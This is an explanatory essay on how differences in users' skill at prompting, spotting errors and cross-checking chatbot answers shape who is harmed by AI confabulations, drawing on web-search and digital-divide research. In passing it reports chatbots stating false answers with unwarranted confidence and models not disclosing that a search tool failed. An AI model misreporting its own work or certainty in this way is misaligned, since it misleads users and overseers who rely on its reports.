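# Unequal skill in questioning and checking AI, and who bears the errors

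## What good use of a chatbot asks of the user

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about a lease or a rash as readily as questions about a recipe, and they sound equally assured whether they are right or wrong. The user therefore has to ask the question well, notice when an answer seems wrong, and decide what to check. Research on web search has shown that people differ in such skills, and that education accounts for part of the difference. Whether the same is true of chatbots, and who bears the consequences of the errors users miss, are newer questions.

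Suppose a woman without a lawyer is sued and asks a chatbot how long she has to respond. It tells her courteously and clearly that she has thirty days from the day she received the court papers, and gives her a sensible list of what to put in the response. Thirty days is the usual limit in California's state courts, but her case is in a US federal court, where the usual limit is twenty-one. If she files on day twenty-eight, she is a week late, and the other side may already have asked the court to rule against her by default.

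Her *prompt*, the text she typed to get the answer, did not mention the court. *Prompting skill* is the ability to ask an AI a question in a way that gets the correct and relevant answer it is capable of giving. Here, she would have needed to know that deadlines differ between courts and to name hers. *Spotting* is recognising from the answer itself, using what one already knows, that it is or may be wrong. A paralegal would have spotted this error immediately. *Cross-checking* is comparing the answer with a source outside the conversation before acting on it. She could have used her summons, because a federal summons has the deadline printed on it.

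A person can easily be good at one of prompting, judging an answer, or checking it, and lack the other skills. A software engineer who uses chatbots all day may write an excellent prompt about a legal deadline, including the court and the date and manner of service, and still have no idea whether the answer is plausible. A paralegal may type five careless words and still catch the error. A retired bus driver who knows no civil procedure and prompts badly may be protected by a lifelong habit of phoning the office concerned before any deadline.

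Some checks take much longer than a phone call. For *HalluHard*, a test of how often chatbots make unsupported claims, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked two postgraduates to compare a little over 120 claims from ten chatbot answers with the academic papers behind them. The job took around ten hours.

A user's *catch rate* is the share of an AI's wrong answers that the user identifies before acting on them, either by spotting the error or by cross-checking the answer. *Over-reliance* is acting on a wrong answer.

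### Where false answers come from

A perfect prompt would have improved the woman's odds of getting the right date but could not have guaranteed it, because of how a chatbot produces text. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developers train on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It does not look up facts unless the developer has connected a search tool. After "you must respond within", a number of days has to follow, and if the training text fixed the right number only weakly, the model supplies a likely-looking one instead. The result is a *confabulation*, a false or invented statement that an AI presents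 as fact, which most of the technical literature calls a hallucination.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages. In the first stage of training, a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones in some area will, for statistical reasons, produce some false ones. Further training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to measure progress discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so any chance of being right makes guessing score better than "I don't know". If a wrong answer were penalized by one point, the guess would earn 2*p* − 1 on average, and guessing would score better only when *p* was above one half. Kalai and colleagues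 want the established tests rescored along these lines.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a confident response whether or not it is correct, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a stronger result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of confabulation across all possible inputs. The proof leaves open how rare confabulation could become on the questions people really ask. The same summary also covers hopeful evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

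Those signals often don't reach the prose. In July 2026 Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which its Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. People who are guessing tend to show it with a pause or an "I think". A chatbot produces true and false sentences by the same process, with the same grammar and tone, so the reader gets no such cue unless the model adds a warning. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests and found that two thirds of the confabulations came with no hedge. Stronger models hedged more often, which should help people who have access to them spot errors.

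### How often current models are wrong

Published error rates measure quite different things. The hardest recall questions are the 6,000 in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, tests AI models independently and keeps an updated table, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The leader, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, so about 12% of its responses are wrong and the remaining 9% or so are refusals or partial answers. When it commits to an answer, it is wrong roughly one time in eight.

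The "hallucination rate" column in the same table is easy to misread. It gives wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, not as a share of all answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, which means it seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third with 8%, presumably because it refuses a great deal. How readily a model refuses is partly a design choice, and it changes how many errors users have to catch. Anthropic noted in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

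Chatbots do far better on easy questions. Fan and colleagues report that a 2025 model with web search already scored 95.1% on a well-known set of short factual questions, which is close to the highest possible score because about 3% of the test's own answers are faulty. The figures for real conversations are older. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, shows at least one major false claim in 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 in its slower "thinking" mode, 11.6% in its standard mode, and 20.6% from the older GPT-4o.

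Newer models have improved on those, though not equally for everyone. In August 2026 OpenAI gave users of its free and cheapest plans a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and users of its more expensive plans a stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares both with their predecessor on three sets of prompts that the company chose for their difficulty. Sol cut factual errors by roughly 60% on all three. Luna did the same on medical, legal and financial prompts, but cut errors by only about 30% on fact-heavy conversations and on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. On those two sets, Luna users face about seven errors for every four that Sol users face. OpenAI cautions that error rates on such prompts do not represent those in everyday use.

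In one of the more difficult tests, Fan and colleagues ran three-turn conversations, required a citation for every factual claim and had an automated judge read the cited sources. They counted a claim as false if the source was wrong or did not support it. For programming, where citations are rare, they counted responses containing an invented package or function.

| Type of question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
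|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Stronger models have since replaced both of these, and the questions were designed to be hard, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. Search helped a great deal in medicine, but in law it helped only one of the two models. It was also much better at removing invented sources than misreported ones. On research papers, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but in 29.5% of claims the source still did not support what the model had written. A working link is therefore poor evidence that the sentence before it is true. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a Google test suite, has separate question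 sets for memory and for search, and the gap between the two scores varies widely by model. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 73.2%.

A user also cannot be certain that a search took place. OpenAI tests for this by giving models tasks that need a search while the search tool is broken, and counting how often the final answer does not mention that the tool was broken. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate at maximum effort was ten times that of the newer Astra.

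Fan and colleagues found that models usually declined to answer about artworks and papers that did not exist, but tended to guess about real ones that were obscure. A small court's local filing rule is also real but obscure. In *Refusing the Impossible*, 33 of the 270 prompts fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, so putting the same question to a second chatbot may produce the same mistake. Asking again in the same conversation is even riskier. In Fan and colleagues' legal, medical and research conversations, the error rate rose with each turn, and between 3% and 20% of the bad references from the first answer appeared again later. Progress is also uneven. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), between 3.63% and 5.02% of the software packages that five recent models named did not exist, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024.

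### Three levels of the digital divide

Research on internet inequality distinguishes three levels of digital divide, which help describe who can meet these demands. The *first-level digital divide* separates people who have access to a technology from people who do not. The *second-level digital divide*, which the sociologist Eszter Hargittai set out in a 2002 study of web searching, is inequality in skills and ways of using the technology among people who have access. The *third-level digital divide* is inequality in the benefits and harms people get from using it. When the review *Determinants of Internet skills, use and outcomes* appeared in 2017, the third level was still the least explored.

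Prompting, spotting errors and cross-checking belong to the second level, and a missed deadline to the third. The levels are less closely linked than they sound. In *The Third-Level Digital Divide*, van Deursen and Helsper (2015) concluded that people of higher social status benefited more from the internet because of what they achieved with it, and that the amount of use did not explain the advantage. Free plans make access, the first level, less of an obstacle for chatbots than it was for the internet, but two people with access may have different products, as the split between Luna and Sol shows.

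### Counting the loss

A simple identity connects the skills to the harm:

**expected loss = number of uses × error rate of the answers received × (1 − catch rate) × average cost of an uncaught error**

The first two terms give the number of wrong answers a person can expect to receive. Multiplying by one minus the catch rate leaves the ones the person misses, and the last term measures the harm they do. The equation is true by definition. It is useful for keeping track of the four terms, because the total can't be worked out from one term without the other three. It includes only harm, not benefit. A person who would otherwise have had no legal advice may be better off even with a fair number of errors, a possibility the New York State Bar Association's task force on AI raised in 2024.

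The catch rate depends on both spotting errors and cross-checking answers. If a person spots a share *s* of wrong answers and cross-checking exposes a share *x* of the rest, the uncaught share is (1 − *s*)(1 − *x*). A habit of checking can thus make up for missing knowledge, as it did for the bus driver. Small differences in the catch rate matter more among people who catch most errors, because a fall from 90% to 80% doubles the loss, while a fall from 20% to 10% adds only an eighth.

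Each term could differ between groups. People who use a chatbot at work all day receive more wrong answers than people who rarely use one, so if heavy users are better educated, this term puts educated people at a disadvantage. The error rate depends on the prompt, the subject and the model, and so partly on what the user pays. NYSBA's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* reports that the bar association's task force worried that people of limited means would end up with "inferior AI-powered technology". Catching errors takes prior knowledge, time or someone to call.

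The harm from a chatbot's mistake depends heavily on a person's *fallback*, the money, time, expert help or second chance that lets them recover, and also on what they asked about. Someone who can afford a lawyer may use a chatbot mostly for emails, while someone who cannot may use it rarely, but for the one question where a wrong date loses the case. Even then, it is uncertain which of them a mistake would harm more. According to Product Law Perspective's *AI Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026), lawyers often tell of courts forgiving late filings by people who represent themselves, so a person with the wrong date might be treated more leniently than a company with counsel. They could not count on this, though. The bar association's article also quotes the rule that such a litigant has "no greater rights than any other litigant", and some courts have fined people without lawyers for citing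 cases that a chatbot invented.

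## What research on web search found about skill and education

Around 2001, researchers began timing and scoring people as they looked for assigned information on the web. Some tests measured whether people could find an answer, a skill close to prompting. Others measured whether people could tell a trustworthy page from a misleading one, which is close to spotting errors and cross-checking. Education made a difference to both skills, though less neatly than the phrase "digital divide" suggests.

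### Who finds things online

*Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002), which gave the second-level divide its name, was a small study. Hargittai drew a random sample of internet users from the suburbs of Mercer County, New Jersey, and 54 of them came to a university office, where she recorded their screens. She asked each person to find five things: local cultural events, music to listen to online, a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion, tax forms, and art made by children. She set no time limit and encouraged people who got stuck to try again.

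Half of them found all five, and ten people found three or fewer. Almost everyone (94%) found the music and the tax forms, but only 61% found the comparison of candidates. Speed varied even more. Among the 27 people who found everything, the fastest needed two and a half minutes and the slowest thirty.

Age was associated with much of this variation. People in their twenties found 4.7 of the five things on average, in about eight minutes, and people in their fifties found 4.1 in nineteen minutes. Experience seemed to help too. People who had been online for two years or less found 3.2 things, and those online for seven years or more found 4.5. But the newcomers were also twelve years older on average, so it is hard to separate the effects of age and experience. Men and women did about equally well.

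Oddly, skill did not rise steadily with education in Hargittai's study. People without a college degree found 4.4 things on average, as many as people with graduate degrees, while people who had stopped at a college degree found only 3.8. Some of those without a degree were still students, but the eight who were not still found 4.1. The sample was poorly suited to detecting an effect of schooling. Forty per cent of the participants had a graduate degree, only one had not finished high school, and the sample excluded inner-city Trenton, where the county's poorest neighbourhoods are. The founding study of the second-level divide therefore provides good evidence that skill varies widely, but only weak evidence that it follows education.

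Clearer evidence about schooling came from the Netherlands. In *Measuring Digital Skills*, van Deursen and van Dijk (2008) gave 109 internet users nine assignments on government websites that the Dutch government expects any citizen with an internet connection to be able to complete. They recruited by quotas for gender, age and education so that people with little schooling were represented. They distinguished four kinds of skill. *Operational skill* is using the software, such as saving a file or filling in a form. *Formal skill* is moving between linked pages without getting lost. *Information skill* is choosing search terms, picking results and evaluating sources. *Strategic skill* is using the information found to reach a goal, which may mean combining several sources and making the right decision. The table gives the share of tasks that each education group completed.

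| Kind of skill | Low education | Medium education | High education | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 67% | 77% | 93% | 80% |
| Formal | 55% | 72% | 85% | 72% |
| Information | 48% | 59% | 76% | 62% |
| Strategic | 10% | 11% | 50% | 25% |

The highly educated had most of the advantage. People with low and medium education differed significantly from each other only on the formal tasks, and they did equally badly on the strategic tasks.

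Age differences depended on the type of task. People aged 55 to 80 completed 64% of the operational tasks, compared with 92% for people under 30, and the gap on formal tasks was just as large. On information tasks, people under 30 completed only 59%, less than people in their thirties (72%) and not significantly more than the oldest group (52%). Van Deursen and van Dijk's *Internet skills and the digital divide* (2011), which covers two such tests, also found that education contributed to all four skills and age only to the operational and formal ones.

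A larger analysis explains why age has this effect. *Rethinking Internet skills* (van Deursen, van Dijk and Peters, 2011) pooled three tests with 306 people, covering government information, leisure and health. Its model separated the direct effect of age on information and strategic skill from the indirect effect through operational and formal skill, the ability to handle the software. All effects are in standard deviations. Age lowered operational and formal skill by 0.67, and information and strategic skill depended on those basics with a strength of 0.77, so the indirect effect was −0.67 × 0.77, or about −0.52. The direct effect was +0.37, meaning that among people who handled the software equally well, the older ones were better at finding and using information. Together the two effects come to −0.15, a slight overall disadvantage due entirely to trouble with the software.

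Years of internet use improved only the operational and formal skills, and hours online per week had no significant effect on any of them. Van Deursen and colleagues suggest that people settle into methods that more or less work and keep repeating their mistakes, especially when nobody is around to point them out. The less educated did not lack practice, since a representative Dutch survey in *The digital divide shifts to differences in usage* (van Deursen and van Dijk, 2014) found that people with little education spent more of their spare time online than the highly educated.

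It is debatable how much these skills were specific to the internet. A person who fails to work out an entitlement on a government website may be bad at searching, not know how the government works, or have trouble reading official prose. Van Deursen and van Dijk acknowledged the problem, and nobody had given comparable people the same tasks on paper. If much of the education gap came from general knowledge and reasoning, much of it would remain even with a tool that is easier to use.

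Hargittai's *Digital Na(t)ives?* (2010) surveyed first-year students at a university in Chicago and found that those with better-educated parents knew more about the web, even after allowing for differences in access and experience. This was evidence against the idea, encouraged by young people's speed with a browser, that they are "digital natives" who are at home with everything online. *Primary School Children's Internet Skills* (van Deursen, Görzig and colleagues, 2014) found that younger children, like the Dutch adults, were better at some kinds of skill than others. They had sufficient operational and formal skills but not sufficient information and strategic skills.

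### Judging a page by leaving it

Most of these tasks had one correct answer on an honest website. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University were interested in dishonest websites. For *Lateral Reading* (2017), they watched 45 people evaluate live web pages: ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers, and 25 first-year Stanford students.

In one task, participants had ten minutes to compare two articles about bullying in schools, and could go anywhere on the web. One article came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with about 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools against anti-bullying programmes that single out any particular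 group of students, but didn't mention how often gay students are bullied.

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians would not choose between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College. The fact-checkers succeeded because they left the College's page after about half a minute on average to see what other sources had written about the organisation. One left after eight seconds, read the Wikipedia entry, which described a socially conservative association, and looked at the sources it cited. He was back at the article within a minute and a half and understood what it was hinting at.

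Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading* because the fact-checkers opened new tabs across the browser, while the others read down the page. Nine of the students and two of the historians never left the College's opening page. They relied on the organisation's name, its logo, the ".org" in the address and the scientific-looking abstract. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the list of references.

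Another task used minimumwage.com, a site that looks like the work of an independent research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm, as did six historians and 40% of the students. One historian left the page to investigate, but she searched for the site's name as separate words, without quotation marks, and got a full page of material from the organisation she was trying to check.

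Formal education can't explain these differences. All the historians had doctorates, and the students attended Stanford, then the most selective university in the United States, while seven of the ten fact-checkers had only a bachelor's degree. The fact-checkers had learned the habit at work. The study was small, though, and Wineburg and McGrew chose sites whose appearance misleads. People who read from top to bottom would have done well on ordinary, honest pages.

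Wineburg's group later tested a much broader population, giving six tasks to 3,446 American high-school students between June 2018 and May 2019. The sample matched the demographic profile of the country's high-school students. *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The students had a live internet connection. In one task they judged whether a website about climate change was reliable, and the instructions reminded them that they could search online, according to a Stanford news release, *High school students are unequipped to spot 'fake news'* (Donald, 2019). Even so, 96% never learned that fossil-fuel companies funded the organisation behind the site. About half (52%) accepted a video of ballot-stuffing in Russia as strong evidence of fraud in an American election, and only three students found out where the video came from. The Stanford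 History Education Group's own summary reports that 90% of students got no credit on four of the six tasks.

Scores varied with the mother's education, socioeconomic status, race, school grade, locality and eligibility for free or reduced-price school lunches, a common indicator of low income. But nearly all of this variation lay near the bottom of the scale. On the climate task, according to the News Literacy Project's *Study*, graders put more than 96% of answers in the lowest of three bands and fewer than 2% in the highest. Coming from an educated family improved a student's chances, but with so few successes in a nationally typical sample, most children of college graduates must have failed as well.

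### Rating one's own skill

Tests like these take a lot of time. Van Deursen and van Dijk needed at least four hours of work for each participant, so they tested only 109 people. Most studies of whole populations therefore ask people to assess themselves, as van Deursen (2011) noted when he introduced a performance test for health information.

Self-ratings can show a gap in skill that tests do not. When the Dutch participants were asked "How good are you in using the Internet?", men rated themselves 3.80 out of 5 on average and women 3.38. The difference was significant, although men and women had done equally well on all four kinds of task. Hargittai wanted a better measure than a bare self-rating from the start. In a 2001 draft of *Second-Level Digital Divide*, she described asking participants how well they understood a list of internet terms, to see whether their ratings matched what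 they did on screen. *Digital Na(t)ives?* relies on ratings of this kind, and its male students scored higher than its female students. Given the Dutch result, some of that difference may reflect confidence rather than skill.

When people rate their own skill in a survey, the results can misstate the skill gap between education groups if one group is more confident than another. If educated people overrate themselves more than others do, the gap looks larger than it is. If they are more aware of what they don't know, it looks smaller. Random errors in self-rating would make differences between groups harder to see but would not create them.

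Survey answers about catching AI errors are even weaker evidence than survey answers about searching, which were already unreliable. People who can't find a tax form know that they have failed, but people who believe a confabulation usually don't. Someone who has caught five of six errors and someone who has caught five of fifty both remember catching five, so they might give the same answer when a survey asks how good they are at noticing that a chatbot is wrong.

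### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot changes the conditions in which people looked for answers on the web, and each change affects the skill gap differently.

The most obvious change with chatbots is that people can ask in ordinary language, without quotation marks or well-chosen keywords. The answer appears in the same window, so there are no menus to get lost in. People therefore no longer need most of what the Dutch researchers counted as operational and formal skill. Older people should gain the most, because in the pooled tests they struggled with the software, but those who got past it were better than the young at finding and using information. Less educated people should gain too, because they also trailed on the basic tasks, by 26 points on the operational ones.

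The widest gap, though, was on strategic tasks, which require people to know their goal and what it depends on. The woman with the court deadline could write a clear question but did not know that the court mattered. Users also still have to read the answers, most of which are several paragraphs long, and van Deursen and van Dijk (2016) point to some evidence that people's capacity to use the internet depends on their ordinary literacy. Users can ask for a simpler version of any answer, but only after recognising that the original was too hard. On balance, plain language should narrow the gap by age more than the gap by education.

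A chatbot also replaces the list of search results with one answer. It selects and combines the sources, the tasks on which the Dutch education groups differed most. If the answer is right, a person with little schooling gets a result that few such people reached unaided in the tests. But the person sees no competing results that might make them doubt a wrong answer.

The net effect depends on how often the chatbot errs. Suppose it gives two users a wrong answer 10% of the time, and the more educated user catches half of those errors while the less educated user catches a fifth. The more educated user then acts on a wrong answer 5% of the time and the less educated user 8%, a gap of three percentage points. The gap on the Dutch information tasks was 28 points, although the comparison is rough because people who failed those tasks could have given up without acting on anything. If the questions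 are so hard that the chatbot is wrong half the time, the same catch rates produce a gap of 15 points. More accurate chatbots would therefore shrink the gap in percentage points, but at any error rate the less educated user in this example acts on 1.6 times as many wrong answers.

Many people never got much protection from the list of search results. Wineburg and McGrew cite a study in which Hargittai and three colleagues watched more than a hundred college students search, and found that they mostly judged a site's credibility by how high Google ranked it. The fact-checkers were choosier, and one skipped the first four results to reach a page that exposed the minimum-wage institute. Digital Promise, an education organisation, calls this habit "click restraint" and recommends that schools teach it. People with that habit lose the most when the list disappears, which also narrows the gap,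 but by making skilled users worse off.

Chatbot users lose the list of results and also other cues, such as the site's name, author and design. In the Stanford studies these cues fooled more people than they helped, so losing them removes some ways of being misled. But it also removes the starting point for lateral reading, which is looking up who is behind a site. A fact-checker could search for "American College of Pediatricians" and learn within two minutes what kind of organisation it was, and the same routine would have worked for a site about mortgages or vaccines. A sentence from a chatbot has no organisation behind it to look up, so the user has to check the claim itself. That requires knowing where to find a reliable answer, such as on the summons or the court's own website. Anyone could learn the lateral reading routine once and use it on any subject, but checking a chatbot's claim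 takes knowledge of the particular subject, which probably favours people with more education.

Some chatbots add links to their answers, so users can again see the names of the sources. Users can also repeat the historians' mistake of being reassured by an article's references without checking whether it reported its sources correctly. Fan and colleagues found that chatbots often cite a real paper for something it does not support.

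The last difference is in what people do when they are unsure. The students who stayed on minimumwage.com clicked through its other pages, and some read its "About" page, which the organisation itself had written. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is similar. It feels like checking, but the reply comes from the system that made the error and may repeat it. Unlike a website, a chatbot can respond to a reader's doubt by running a new search and correcting itself, but the user can't tell from the reply alone whether the second answer is better.

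Cross-checking therefore still means leaving the conversation, just as lateral reading meant leaving the page. People have less reason to leave a chatbot because it will answer any further question on the spot. This should widen the gap between people who habitually look elsewhere and people who do not. The historians showed that this habit does not simply come with education. Practice is also unlikely to help much, since hours online did not improve the judgement of Dutch web users, who at least knew when they had failed to find something.

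## Whether people's prompts differ by background, and whether it matters

The wording of people's prompts may vary with schooling, income or job, but different wording doesn't necessarily produce worse answers. The woman with the court deadline would have had a better chance of getting the right date with "got served in federal court how long to anser" than with an elegant paragraph that left out the court. Showing that groups write different prompts therefore doesn't show that the differences make answers worse, which needs separate evidence. There is fairly good evidence that prompts differ, but the evidence that this makes answers worse is patchier, and one striking correlation concerns style.

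### What people of different status type

Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, surveyed 1,000 native English speakers, nearly all in the United Kingdom or the United States. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder of social standing, and the researchers counted rungs 1 to 3 as low status, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. They also asked each person for the last ten questions or requests they had sent to a chatbot, and collected 6,482 in total.

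| | Low | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Average concreteness of the words (1 = abstract, 5 = concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with a greeting or similar pleasantry | 6.34% | 5.08% | 4.29% |
| Prompts with jargon | 3.32% | 4.16% | 4.94% |

Upper-status users' prompts were about a third shorter than low-status users', a statistically significant difference. The difference in concreteness was also significant, but it was less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, too small to notice when comparing two prompts. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. The paper's abstract lists saying "hello" and "thank you" among the habits of lower-status users, but that difference was not statistically significant.

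Bassignana and colleagues suspect that people of higher status need fewer words because they have a wider vocabulary, but they found no significant difference in their own measures of vocabulary. Some of the difference in length may come from what each group used chatbots for. Upper- and middle-status participants did more coding, data analysis and editing, while low-status participants did more brainstorming, general-knowledge questions and plain chatting. It's also unclear which group the difference in length would favour, since extra words may be a greeting or detail that the answer depends on.

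Two of the collected prompts are requests for a cover letter. A low-status participant typed "Write me a covering letter for a restauraunt job", and an upper-status participant typed "Create a cover letter for a new role as a communication manager". Apart from a spelling mistake, these are the same request. Both include the job but nothing about the applicant, so a chatbot can only produce a generic letter for either person. Similarly, "What is the best way to reduce my debt" came from the low-status group and "how long should I invest for?" from the upper-status group, and neither includes a sum, an interest rate or a date. Bassignana and colleagues picked these examples to show how topics differ, so they may not be typical, but in them the groups differ far more in what they need help with than in how well they ask.

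A simple program that looked only at which words a prompt contained could still tell the groups apart to some extent. It scored 39 out of 100 at guessing the writer's group, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common group. Words such as "restaurant" and "invest" may account for part of the difference.

Paid survey-takers probably use more technology than most people, and some may have made up their prompts or had a chatbot write them, which would blur real differences. More fundamentally, the study did not measure how good the answers were. It raises a reasonable concern that people who write in simpler, more concrete language will get less useful replies if models work better with sophisticated prompts, but its data can't test this.

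### Whether an educated prompt gets a better answer

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, came closer to testing it. They took a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025 and had Claude itself estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompts and, separately, the replies. The average estimates for prompts and replies had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They took this as a sign that "how humans prompt the AI determines how effective it can be".

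The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because a reply that takes more schooling to read isn't necessarily more accurate. Someone who asks in everyday language how long they have to answer a summons will probably get a reply in everyday language, and a lawyer who cites the rule will get a denser one. Both replies could wrongly say thirty days. A plain reply also helps a reader with little schooling.

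The subject of a conversation also affects both numbers in the same way. Requests for help with software took 13.8 years of schooling to understand, as did Claude's responses, while the figures for organising everyday life were 9.1 for requests and 9.4 for responses. A surgeon's request for help planning a birthday party would score low despite the surgeon's education. Places where people mostly use Claude for programming will therefore have high averages for both prompts and responses, however much phrasing affects the responses.

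The same dataset has a more relevant measure, Claude's judgement of whether each conversation achieved what the user wanted. Claude counted 67% of them as successes. If educated prompting produced better results, places with more educated prompts should have more successes. This was true among US states, but countries with more educated prompts had fewer successes. The link among states was no longer significant when Appel and colleagues held constant income per person, the type of use, the estimated length of the task and several other factors. They suggest that educated populations may bring harder tasks, which fits their finding that Claude succeeded on 70% of tasks needing less than a high-school education and 66% of college-level ones. With only 50 states to compare, the analysis could easily miss a modest effect, so it leaves the question open.

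Experience with chatbots has a clearer link to success. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) used conversations from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. Part of that gap came from the groups bringing different tasks, since it shrank to about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company. It rose to 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the purpose and the country.

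One explanation is that people learn to ask better questions. However, the comparison is between different people at one moment and doesn't follow anyone as they learn. Early users may have been programmers or unusually keen, and people who got poor results and gave up are missing from the data, which makes the remaining users look skilled. Anthropic raises both problems itself. The measure of success also has a weakness. A model grading a transcript can usually detect whether the user ended up with a working spreadsheet, but it may well count a confident wrong date as a success because it comes from the same family as the model that made the mistake. The 4 points could therefore reflect finished tasks more than accurate facts.

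The Dutch studies of web use found that years of experience improved only people's handling of the software, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that people learn by doing. If experience does help with chatbots, the benefit will be uneven. In Bassignana and colleagues' survey, low-status participants used chatbots less often than upper-status ones, so they would have had less practice, regardless of how they write.

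### The same problem with and without a person in between

A more direct way to measure how much accuracy is lost through people's prompting is to compare a model's answers to problems given word for word with the answers lay people give after working through the same problems with the model. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) did this in *ChatBench*, using 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard test of AI models. They asked GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b each question 50 times. They also recruited people on Prolific, who had to chat with one of the models before answering and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

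Only 34% of the conversations went the way the standard test assumes, with the person passing on the question almost verbatim and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues then looked at more than 300 conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong, even though the model had answered that question correctly in all 50 trials. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so most of the errors were not cases of people ignoring good advice. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. In most cases the person's first real prompt was not a close copy of the question. Often it was a related but vaguer question, such as a mathematics problem missing one of the facts needed to solve it.

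People's prompts sometimes helped. On questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong on its own, some people reached the right answer with its help, and in about half of those conversations the model had supplied it. Most people who needed help did better with a chatbot than without one. Among participants who first answered alone, the chatbot led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. But test scores overstated the benefit of a better model. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models answered alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them.

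Medical questions produced a much larger loss. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios in which they were the patient. Each person had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model with web search), or whatever sources they would normally use.

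When the researchers pasted in the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people using their normal sources, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website, did better. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People with a chatbot did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without one.

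The transcripts help to separate bad questions from bad use of the answers. The models alone outscored the people using them by about 60 percentage points. A relevant condition came up in roughly 69% of conversations, so about 26 of those points were lost because none came up. The remaining 34 or more were lost because people failed to choose a relevant condition that the chatbot had suggested. Better prompts would therefore have closed less than half of the gap. The chatbots suggested a little over two conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

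Prompting skill also wasn't responsible for all of the first 26 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steer the reply towards one possibility. Seven of the 16 supplied more symptoms later, and a chatbot might have got more by asking. But two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one got the dangerous advice to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to seek emergency care. The first person's question wasn't worse in any way they could have recognised.

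Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with a model, GPT-4o, instructing it to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult the same chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones. Part of the difference may come from medical knowledge that GPT-4o still had despite its instructions, but the result suggests that a fluent reader who passes on the right details gets much more from the same tool.

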